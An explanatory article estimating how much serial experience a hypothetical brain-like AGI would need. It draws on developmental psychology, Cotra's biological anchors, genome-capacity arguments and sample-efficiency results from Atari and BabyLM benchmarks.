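# How Much Serial Experience a Brain-Like AI Would Need, and How Far It Could Be Compressed

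## Why training time matters for a machine that learns like a brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of it that would run learning and decision algorithms of the same kind as the human brain's. Nobody has built one, and nobody yet understands the brain's algorithms well enough to program them. Such a program would at first know almost nothing, like a newborn, and its makers would have to give it experience until it reached the competence of an adult.

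Humans take about two decades to reach adult competence. A machine that has to learn everything in sequence, at the speed of a human brain, will take decades too. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, guessed in his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* that training would take "maybe a couple weeks".

How much warning the world gets depends a good deal on how long training takes. If a system needs fifteen years to grow up, it spends most of them as something like a child, and people have time to study it, argue about it and pass laws. If it needs only two weeks, it could go from an early experiment to a human-level mind before the people overseeing it have time to respond. Training time also limits how fast developers can learn from their mistakes, since they must complete a full training run to discover a flaw that shows only in the adult system.

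All of this depends on somebody finding the algorithm. Byrnes expects that to happen, and he expects that large language models (LLMs, the systems trained mainly to predict human text that dominate AI today) will never become AGI by themselves. His view of LLMs is a minority one. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a continuous path to superintelligence. But the question of training time arises for anyone who thinks a brain-like program is possible, whether or not they agree with him about LLMs.

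### From algorithm to infant

Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Turing thought this more promising than programming an adult mind directly, because he hoped a child's brain would be simple enough to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. People who otherwise like his proposal now disagree about that assumption.

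The proposal in its current form rests on the claim that most of the brain learns from scratch, meaning that it starts with random or uninformative connections and becomes useful only through learning within a lifetime. Byrnes holds that this is true of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain; the striatum, a deep structure involved in choosing actions; and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, best known for its part in coordinating movement. These regions fill about nine-tenths of the brain. He describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, laid out in about 100 million repeating units with six or so layers each. The rest of the brain, chiefly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. It keeps the body running, produces reflexes, and supplies the signals of pain, hunger and satisfaction that guide learning in the other regions.

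On Byrnes's account, genes specify the newborn brain's learning rules, the large-scale wiring between its regions and the signals that count as success, so it is not a blank slate. He illustrates this with an invented bird that hatches with an inborn sense of what a good song sounds like but no idea how to produce one. It experiments until its singing matches that sense. Most people would call the song innate, although the bird learned it from scratch. Image-recognition networks are similar. Their designers build in the assumption that useful patterns are local and can appear anywhere in a picture, but the connection strengths start out random.

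One piece of evidence for the claim is that different areas of cortex look alike. A single learning algorithm fed different inputs would explain how such similar tissue handles vision, language, planning and movement. Newborns provide further evidence. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who study how infants come to control their bodies, argue that the cortex does not direct eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

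Critics of this claim argue that the cortex gets much of its organization before any experience of the outside world, partly from waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina. Neurons in the visual cortex of animals raised with their eyelids shut still respond to edges at particular angles. On this view, nobody can say exactly when the brain's setup ends and its learning begins, and an animal without this early organization might never learn enough in the time it has. If the critics are right, programmers would have to write more before training could begin, but the machine would probably then have less to learn.

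If Byrnes is broadly right, though, and somebody works out the algorithm, they will have a method for acquiring knowledge but not the knowledge itself. That knowledge includes facts such as that tires are usually black, and skills such as how to calm a frightened friend or which trick to try on a certain kind of equation. It is stored in the strengths of roughly a hundred trillion connections between neurons, which each person's history sets differently. Scanning an adult's brain and copying it neuron by neuron would capture those strengths, but that is a separate project with its own difficulties.

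A brain-like AGI has to learn the way a brain does, but it need not copy neurons. For example, some circuits in the nervous system drive a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop of a few dozen cells. A programmer who understood what such a circuit was for could replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave. The AGI would still start out knowing as little as a brain does, because it would learn in the same way.

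Byrnes compares the result to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with random moves and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. He argues that LLMs get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, which quickly gives them a great deal of human knowledge. A brain-like learner could read the same books, but its training would take time because it would start out ignorant and have to work out what they meant, as a student does.

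### Two clocks and two kinds of experience

Subjective time is time measured by the learner's own stream of experience, while wall-clock time is measured by a clock in the room where the computer stands. A patient under general anesthetic for four hours of wall-clock time usually wakes with the sense that hardly any time has passed, so almost no subjective time has gone by. For a fast machine the gap would run the other way, because a program working at ten times the speed of a brain would live through ten subjective days in one wall-clock day.

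Serial experience is experience that one learner must have in sequence, because later learning depends on earlier learning. A child learns to count, then to add, then to multiply, so hiring three tutors to teach all three in the same hour would not help.

World-paced experience cannot be sped up, because it involves real people, robots or other real-world processes. A gardener who wants to know whether tomatoes do better against the south wall has to wait for the summer. A machine talking with a person also has to wait, because the person answers at human speed however quickly the machine thinks.

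A simple piece of accounting ties these quantities together. It is this reference's own and comes from none of the works discussed here:

**T = W + S/k**

T is the wall-clock length of one training run. W is the wall-clock time taken by world-paced experience. S is the remaining subjective time the learner must live through in sequence, and k is the speed-up factor, the number of subjective seconds the learner experiences per wall-clock second. The values below are invented to illustrate the formula.

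| World-paced experience (W) | Remaining serial experience (S) | Speed-up (k) | Length of the run (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 years | 1 | 20 years |
| none | 20 years | 10 | 2 years |
| none | 20 years | 100 | 73 days |
| 6 months | 20 years | 100 | about 8.4 months |
| 6 months | 5 years | 100 | about 6.6 months |

If W is zero, a faster computer shortens the run in proportion to its speed. But with W at six months, the run takes at least six months on any computer, and cutting S from twenty years to five saves less than two months. Even a modest amount of unavoidable real-world practice can therefore add more to the length of the run than years of study at high speed.

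Proposals for shortening a machine's training time change different terms of the sum. Faster hardware raises k. A good simulator moves experience out of W and into S, where faster hardware can shorten it. To help, parallel copies and ready-made components would have to remove experience from S altogether. A learner with better sample efficiency than a child, meaning that it needs less data or interaction to reach the same skill, would start with a smaller S.

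The formula covers only one successful run, leaving out the failed runs before it and the engineering between them. It treats k as constant. It also adds W and S/k as though they never overlapped, but a fast learner could read a good deal while a slow human partner composed a reply. When that happens, the formula somewhat overestimates T.

### The lifetime anchor

The best-known attempt to quantify a machine's training measures it in computation. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when developers would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that the method treats computing power as a key bottleneck to progress. Cotra set out six hypotheses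 about how much computation training would require, drawing on biology for comparison.

One of the six is the lifetime anchor, which multiplies the brain's estimated computing rate by the number of seconds from birth to adulthood. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She took the years to adulthood as about 30, which is close to 10⁹ seconds:

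**10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP**

The brain's computing rate is less certain than the age at which people become adults. Setting adulthood at 20 lowers the total by a third, whereas estimates of the computing rate differ by a factor of ten or more, and the total varies with them.

Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP figure by a factor centered on 1,000, partly because human artifacts tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts and partly because neural networks seemed to need much more data than people do. That moves the center to about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still far below the medians of her neural-network hypotheses. Those hypotheses extrapolate from how existing networks scale, and their medians are somewhere between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

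Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%. It fitted badly with what researchers had measured about the size and data needs of neural networks, and it implied that transformative AI should perhaps have existed already. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* quotes her point that the hypothesis gave a substantial probability to success with less computing than the largest training run of 2019. That run used about 10²³ FLOP and produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI for playing the video game StarCraft II. On the same hypothesis, spending between $30 million and $1 billion would have made success likely, and many companies had that much money.

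Byrnes, who wrote that 2021 essay, answers that no company can buy a training run for an algorithm nobody has discovered, and that measurements of today's networks may not apply to a different kind of learner. Given his premise, both points are correct. Cotra had set that premise aside, so we can learn little from her 5% about how much computing a brain-like program would need if somebody had one. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn kept her framework but raised the weight to 10% in his best guess and 16% in an aggressive variant.

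In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits her forecast with predicting the current AI boom but says its headline date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. That date depended on how she weighted all six hypotheses and on her forecasts of spending and progress, none of which affect the multiplication behind the lifetime anchor.

The anchor doesn't specify how long training would take. A computer that worked at the brain's estimated rate would need the full 30 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. One that performed 10¹⁸ operations per second would finish in under twelve days, if it could devote all its speed to a single stream of experience. In her framework, Cotra estimated that a network working at human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second, where a pass is one calculation from input to output. She acknowledged that for tasks whose results take a long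 subjective time to show, developers would have to run thousands of passes per second to keep the wall-clock training time from being too long.

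## What a human childhood supplies

By age 20, a person who is awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours, or 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds. Cotra's lifetime anchor used 10⁹ seconds because it ran to about age 30 and included sleep. At her central estimate of the brain's computing rate, the brain performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in the waking hours before age 20, less than half her total.

Sixteen waking hours a day is too high for young children. *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment* recorded infants for an average of 15.4 hours a day, or 9.1 hours excluding naps. If children sleep about 14 hours a day in their first year, 10 at primary school and 9 in their teens, the total to age 20 falls to roughly 100,000 waking hours. The brain also stabilizes new memories during sleep, so a machine might need some equivalent of sleep too.

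### Words, steps and bits

Researchers have measured speech more thoroughly than most other parts of a child's experience. One team had 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area put a small recorder in their child's clothing for a full day each month, and used software to estimate how many adult words the recorder picked up. Children between two months and four years old heard about 12,300 adult words in a 12-hour day, or about 4.5 million a year. The count includes adults talking to each other nearby but excludes television.

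The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that the organizers started from 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded up to 100 million. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) assumes a soft upper bound of a million words a month for an American child, which would come to 144 million by the same age. Reading makes the total harder to estimate. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports little agreement among researchers on how much of a realistic dataset should be text.

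Children probably need fewer words than they typically hear. In another set of home recordings, of children aged two to four, the count ranged from about 3,200 to 45,500 adult words a day. In the Denver study, the number of adult words explained at most 8% of the variation in children's scores on language and cognitive tests. Children in quiet homes generally learn to talk too. But none of these homes was silent, and nobody knows the minimum number of words a child needs.

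Infants also get a lot of practice at moving. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues observed 12- to 19-month-olds at free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. *Learning to Move in a Changing Body in a Changing World* (Cole and Adolph, 2023) puts the daily total at about 14,000 steps, which implies around six hours of such play. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives about 9,000. At either rate, an infant takes around two million steps in the first six months of walking. It is unknown how many of those steps are necessary, or how much leg movement an infant needs before walking can begin.

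The senses receive even more raw data. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that each of the six million color-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 gigabits per second for the whole eye. The optic nerve passes on at most 100 megabits per second. People's actions carry far less information. An advanced typist produces two five-character words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found rates between about 5 and 50 bits per second for tasks as varied as reading, playing Tetris and memorizing a shuffled deck of cards.

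A person whose senses took in a gigabit per second would receive about 50 petabytes during their waking hours up to age 20. At 10 bits per second, the same person would use about half a gigabyte. Estimates of a child's "training data" for comparison with a machine's can therefore differ by a factor of 100 million, depending on which rate we count.

Zheng and Meister think 10 bits per second is the right rate to use for learning. They calculate that a person who absorbed information at that rate, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. But as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, and a child may learn a lot from sights and sounds that don't affect what it is doing at the time.

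Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganized itself to match. Even if they had learned the new range perfectly, they would have acquired only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This calculation assumes that genes have already built the visual circuits and that experience only adjusts a few settings. A learner that had to discover the circuits for itself would need much more information, so half a gigabyte is best treated as a low estimate.

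### Waiting for the body

Children spend some of childhood waiting for their bodies to grow. Newborns held upright often make stepping movements, but according to *Extended Skill Learning* these disappear at around two months and usually return only when the child starts to walk, toward the end of the first year. The psychologist Esther Thelen showed that the steps disappear largely because babies' legs get heavier faster than they get stronger. Infants who had stopped stepping started again when she lowered their legs into water.

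Toddlers take their first unsupported steps between about 8 and 18 months, as *The Impact of Different Periods of Walking Experience on Kinematic Gait Parameters* reports, and they keep refining their gait until about age seven. Cole and Adolph report that wearing a thin disposable diaper makes an infant's walking worse by about as much as having five weeks less walking experience.

A robot with a full-sized body would not have to wait for its bones to harden, but it might miss something useful by not growing. Infants go 2 to 63 days without growing, then grow 0.5 to 2 centimeters in a single day, so they have to keep adjusting to a new body. Cole and Adolph argue that this is part of what makes people good at moving in unfamiliar conditions. If they are right, some of the time a child spends waiting for its body to mature is also training.

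The brain matures over the same years. Myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals along nerve fibers, continues to spread into a person's twenties. Learning and myelination affect each other, so this time is not purely waiting. When researchers prevented adult mice from making new myelin-producing cells, the mice were worse at learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs.

Premature babies help to separate the effects of maturation and experience, because they start hearing speech outside the womb months before other babies conceived at the same time. Marcela Peña, Janet Werker and Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz tested how well infants born about three months early could tell consonants apart. Despite their extra exposure, these infants became attuned to the sounds of their native language no sooner after conception than full-term infants did, so maturation seems to determine the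 timing at this early stage.

Evidence from older children, however, suggests that the order of the stages comes from the task of learning a language rather than from a biological timetable. Jesse Snedeker, Joy Geren and Carissa Shafto followed preschoolers who had been adopted from China into American families and had to start again in English. Although the children's brains were years more mature than an infant's, they went through the same stages as infants, beginning with single words that were mostly nouns. They went through them faster, which could be because their brains were more mature, or because they already knew one language and a good deal about the world.

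School adds another delay because the whole class has to move at one pace. An American pupil spends about 15,000 hours there over 13 years. Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen compared children in Jerusalem who were almost the same age but in different grades because of the cutoff date for starting school. On most verbal tests, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did. This suggests that instruction improves children's skills more than growing older does, at least for the skills those tests measure. But a year of age also includes a year of life outside school, so the study does not isolate the effect of biological maturation.

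Researchers know least about adolescence. By about 16, teenagers reason roughly as well as adults when they have time to think, but their self-control under pressure keeps improving into their twenties. This may come from the brain maturing, or from the practice teenagers get once adults let them make their own decisions. Researchers can't raise teenagers without one or the other to separate the effects, so there is no reliable figure for how much of the 20 years is needed for learning rather than for the brain to mature.

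### Childhoods with something missing

Congenital blindness removes most of the raw sensory data in Zheng and Meister's accounting, yet people born blind grow up to hold the same range of jobs and ideas as sighted people. This is evidence that intelligence does not depend on the amount of sensory data a person receives.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how blind children learn language. One child, Kelli, had been blind since soon after birth. When they told her to "look up", she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. Kelli had worked out that looking meant exploring, and she explored with her hands. She also understood that other people could see things at a distance, although she could not. Blind children often reach for objects, crawl and walk later than sighted children, so sight evidently helps. But they can develop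 adult competence without it, using hearing, touch and what people tell them.

The evidence on deafblind people is thinner because it consists mainly of individual histories. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after some ordinary experience of language. Marie Heurtin, born in France in 1885 and by most accounts deaf and blind from birth, had none. At ten she entered a convent school, where a teacher taught her to communicate through signs made in her hand. She later learned braille and helped teach other deafblind pupils. Her case suggests that touch alone can carry enough information for a person to learn language, even after a late start. But she had constant attention from a devoted teacher, and nobody recorded how many others failed with the same help.

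Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, often from infancy, but leaves the senses intact. Many children with it never walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with the disease and compared them with their siblings and with other healthy children. The patients scored in the normal range. So a child does not have to walk, climb or fall over thousands of times to develop normal intelligence. However, most of these children could speak, use their hands to some extent, and ask other people to move things for them. Far fewer studies cover children who can hardly move at all, and some have found lower scores.

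Children also find other ways of getting around. Cole and Adolph point out that infants born without legs learn to walk on their arms, and those born without any limbs roll and scoot.

An experiment on kittens suggests that some control over movement matters. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other in a basket, so both had similar visual experience but only one controlled it. The kittens in the basket failed to put out their paws as a surface approached and did not avoid a visible drop. They recovered after a couple of days of moving freely. The experiment supports the idea that a learner has to act, but the quick recovery suggests that some skills may need only a modest amount of action.

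None of these children grew up without other people. The best experiment on social contact began in Bucharest in 2000, when Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah studied 136 young children living in Romanian orphanages. They assigned half of them at random to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay in institutions, and the children who moved before the age of two gained the most. Because the assignment was random, differences between the children themselves are unlikely to explain the gap. But a foster family supplies conversation, affection, toys and attention together, so the study doesn't show which of them a machine would need.

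### Learning language late, or inventing one

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and some get no usable language for years. This harms the children, but it also lets researchers separate the effect of starting a language late from that of having practiced it less.

Elissa Newport tested deaf adults who had used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years. Some had signed from birth, some had started between four and six, and others after 12. All three groups handled basic word order well, but even after decades of daily use, those who had started later made more mistakes with the small changes of movement that alter a sign's meaning.

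Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi compared two groups of deaf adults who had learned to sign at similar ages, well into their school years. One group had been able to hear and speak as small children before going deaf. The other had been born deaf and had little language before learning to sign. The first group did much better. Learning to sign late did little harm to people who already had a language, so what hurt the second group was missing out on a first language. For a machine, this would mean that the order of experience can matter as much as the amount.

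These studies do not show that thought is impossible without language. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) reports findings from Ev Fedorenko's laboratory that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage, can still think logically and plan strategies. But they had generally used language for decades before the damage, so we cannot tell from their cases whether a child could learn to think as well without it.

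Deaf children in Nicaragua created their own language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and communicated with their families through homemade gestures. A school in Managua then brought many deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children combined their gestures into a shared system. Younger children who joined later made it more regular.

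Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek tested this by showing a cartoon to 30 signers from three successive groups of pupils. When the earliest pupils described a character rolling downhill, they usually showed the rolling and the downward movement in a single gesture, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture while talking. Later pupils more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Languages generally divide events into parts like this, which lets speakers recombine the parts.

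Children can develop a language without being given a finished grammar, but they seem to need one another, because deaf children who stay isolated invent useful gestures but not a full language. It also took several groups of children, arriving over years, to produce the kind of language that a child in an ordinary family hears from birth. The children may have used inherited abilities that a brain-like program would lack unless its makers built them in.

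Jennie Pyers and Senghas tested whether signers could follow a picture story about a person with a mistaken belief. The first pupils, by then adults, did worse than younger signers who had entered the school after them. When retested about two years later, the older group had improved and had begun to use more signs for thinking and knowing. Most hearing children understand mistaken beliefs by about five. The first pupils had not learned to do so in more than 20 years of ordinary life, and apparently learned by spending more time among people who talked about such beliefs.

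### Why some learning has a deadline

A critical period is a stretch of development when experience has a much stronger or more lasting effect than it has later. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that keeping one of a kitten's eyes shut for part of its first three months left the kitten nearly blind in that eye, even after they reopened it. Keeping an adult cat's eye shut had no such effect.

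Later work, mostly on mice and rats, showed how the brain controls this timing. The period opens when certain inhibitory cells, which quiet their neighbors, have matured enough. Takao Hensch and colleagues found that mice engineered to have weak inhibition never entered the critical period for vision until the researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that strengthens inhibition. Experience also affects the timing, since raising an animal in darkness delays the whole process. The period closes partly because mesh-like structures form around the inhibitory cells and help hold connections in place. When Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats with an enzyme, closing one eye could again reshape the rats' visual cortex.

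A programmer who understood these mechanisms could leave the brakes out, or release them whenever the machine needed to relearn something. But the brakes are probably useful, because if the early visual areas kept changing, the areas that depend on their signals would have to keep relearning what those signals meant.

The deadline for learning a first language may have a different cause, since nobody has traced it to these cells in people. One proposal is that habits from early learning interfere with later learning, in which case a machine could have the same trouble even without biological brakes. Mayberry's results count against that as a full explanation, because the people who had learned the least language beforehand did worst. A first language may build general skills that later learning needs. If so, a machine would have to acquire those skills too, though it might be able to do so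 at any point.

### How much experience a person uses

The evidence gives a fairly firm upper limit for the waking experience a person uses to reach age 20, but the lower limit is much less certain. The lowest estimate below counts the waking hours of the first five years, when children learn to move and talk, and only school hours after that. It leaves out everything older children learn from friends, books, sports and chores.

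| What counts as experience | Hours | Years of continuous waking time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 waking hours a day to age 20 | 117,000 | 13.3 |
| Waking hours with typical sleep for each age | 100,000 | 11.4 |
| Waking hours to age 5, plus 13 years of school | 36,000 | 4.1 |

A defensible range is therefore about 36,000 to 117,000 hours. At a speed-up of 100, a machine would live through that in 15 to 49 days, if none of the experience depended on the real world. The top of the range is safer to plan around, because billions of people have become competent adults on about that much. The closest thing to evidence for a lower figure comes from prodigies such as Ruth Lawrence, who earned a mathematics degree from Oxford at 13, after about 65,000 waking hours. But she was exceptionally gifted, and mathematics is only a small part of what an adult knows how to do.

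## Would a brain-like learner need as much experience as a child

Byrnes argues that a program running the brain's learning algorithm on a child's experience should learn as much from it as the child does. Moving the algorithm from cells to chips changes how fast it runs, but not how much it learns from an hour of experience. The human range of 36,000 to 117,000 hours is therefore the natural starting estimate for a machine.

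The argument depends on whether the algorithm includes the wiring and drives that a newborn's genes supply, because the builders would have to reproduce those too. Newborns turn toward faces and voices, for example, so they start learning from other people right away. A team that worked out how the cortex learns but left out these drives might build a learner that spends much of its childhood attending to things that teach it little.

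Nobody knows how much more experience a learner would need because of such an omission. If it needed ten times as much, the top of the range would rise to 1.17 million hours, or 133 years of continuous waking time. At a speed-up of 100, that would take 16 months, compared with 49 days for the human amount.

A brain-like learner could also need less experience than a child. Evolution produced brains that learn well enough for animals that also have to eat and avoid predators, and developers could try changes that never arose in evolution. But they would have to experiment to find the changes that help, and each experiment might need a long training run.

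### How much the genome could encode

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits to store, which means the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections would take 12.5 terabytes, almost 17,000 times what the genome can hold. DNA therefore can't contain an adult's knowledge.

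The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He gives the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, which is four times the actual size, so correcting the figure strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution supplied something more like hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training a network, and loss functions, which measure the error that training is meant to reduce. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher whom Patel interviewed, thinks the loss functions were the more important of the two.

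The genome has plenty of room for both. If only 1% of it concerned how the brain learns, that would still be 7.5 megabytes, more than twice the text of *War and Peace*. Even a short instruction can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. For example, image-recognition networks have a built-in assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. The assumption takes only a few lines of code, and because of it a network doesn't have to learn what a wheel looks like separately in each position.

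Finding the right few lines could take a lot of computation. Another of Cotra's six hypotheses is that developers would have to match the computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor. Developers who understood the brain could copy evolution's results without repeating its search, but they would have to understand the inborn parts as well as the learning rule.

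### What prior knowledge is worth

People often look like fast learners because they already know a lot. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing a video game so that it no longer did. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed the game's appearance but kept the same layout and goal, and gave each version to 120 people without instructions.

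| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures that hide where the character can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects with misleading looks, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 minutes |
| Hidden walkways, with every platform and ladder also looking different | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks everywhere, most of them decoys | 7.7 minutes |
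| All of these visual cues masked together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with three in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. Twenty minutes probably understates the difficulty, since many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others going.

The redrawn games might have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The full game was too hard for the agent, so they tested it on a smaller one. Masking the cues made no significant difference to the agent, except that it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The agent did have that one piece of prior knowledge, because its image-recognition network had a built-in assumption about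 patterns.

Prior knowledge doesn't account for the whole gap, however. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers disguised the objects, while the agent took about 4 million either way. Disguising the objects cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the larger game, they would still have been about 120 times more efficient than the agent. Some of the remaining advantage surely comes from prior knowledge too, because the players still understood gravity, arrow keys and the idea that a game has a goal. Part of the gap also reflects the agent's age, since agents in 2018 were much less efficient than today's.

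Children learn much of this knowledge after birth. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies treat objects as connected wholes by two months, begin grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. A brain-like learner would learn the same things in its own early childhood, and the human range already includes that time. Its makers would have to add only the inborn part, and the game experiment can't show how large that part is.

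In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse experiment by giving a program, EMPA, some of the knowledge people have. EMPA starts with the ideas that the world contains objects, that objects of one kind behave alike, that some of them chase or flee, and that things happen when objects touch. It uses these ideas to propose possible rules for a new game, keeps those that best explain what it has observed, and plans by simulating the game. When unsure, it brings together objects it has not yet observed touching.

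The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with every object drawn as a plain colored block. They measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. A standard deep-learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The deep-learning agent took 250,000 steps to solve two and never solved the rest.

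This shows that the right knowledge can reduce the experience needed by a factor of a thousand, but the researchers gave EMPA a lot of help. They supplied a list of objects and their positions, whereas a person has to find them on the screen. They also wrote its hypotheses in the same language that defines the games, so the true rules were always among the possibilities. Nobody has written down an equivalent set of starting ideas for the real world. EMPA also relied on deliberate exploration, and it failed badly at many games when Tsividis and colleagues made it explore randomly instead.

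### How quickly artificial learners learn now

In 2015 DeepMind published a deep Q-learning network (DQN) that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. It practiced each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the tester's scores as its human reference.

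Researchers now often give the machine about two hours as well. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts to 1.85 hours of play. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. EfficientZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first to beat the human on both mean (1.90) and median (1.16) scores. DQN had needed 500 times more data to reach a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96.

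*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29. Its agent beats the human on 15 of the 26 games. It scores 61,810 at Asterix, where the human scored about 8,500, but only 100 at the detective game Private Eye, where the human scored almost 70,000. It scores zero at Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a road. The agent does best at games that reward fast reactions every few seconds and worst at those that need long searches or patience.

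These agents get more from each action by doing more computation. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict how the game will respond, plans with those predictions, and re-examines old experience as its skill improves. Other agents train on their experience more often. DQN updated its network once for every four actions, while BBF, an agent from 2023, works best with eight updates for every action.

Making the network larger doesn't reliably help when data is scarce. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) started with a version of BBF that scored 0.84, averaged over the middle half of the results. Making it about five times larger lowered the score to 0.72. Averaging the estimates of five separate networks of the original size raised the score to 0.96 but used about eight times as much computing as one network. In *Probing the Impact of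 Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) also found that larger networks predicted some games worse. But when Kim trained a single network on all 26 games, added size helped in every one. That is encouraging for a brain-like learner, which would be very large and have varied experience, although Kim's data came from an expert agent that had already practiced for hundreds of millions of steps.

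General knowledge does not yet replace practice at Atari games. *AtariBench* (2026) compared how models trained on text and images and agents trained on one game each performed in 30 seconds of play. The specialized agents ranked first on 14 of 16 games.

Language offers a comparison closer to a whole childhood. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about 150,000 times the 100 million words that *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives for a 13-year-old's exposure to language. The main track of the 2026 BabyLM Challenge again limits training text to the same 100 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computing as they like (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

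*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results under these rules. One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The organizers' baseline gets 74.7% right and the best new model 78.2%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 89% for people. The new model gets only 55.4% on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing also gets 50%, and 22.3% on a test of keeping track of what is where in a story, where guessing gets 20%. Today's networks can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but very little about the world.

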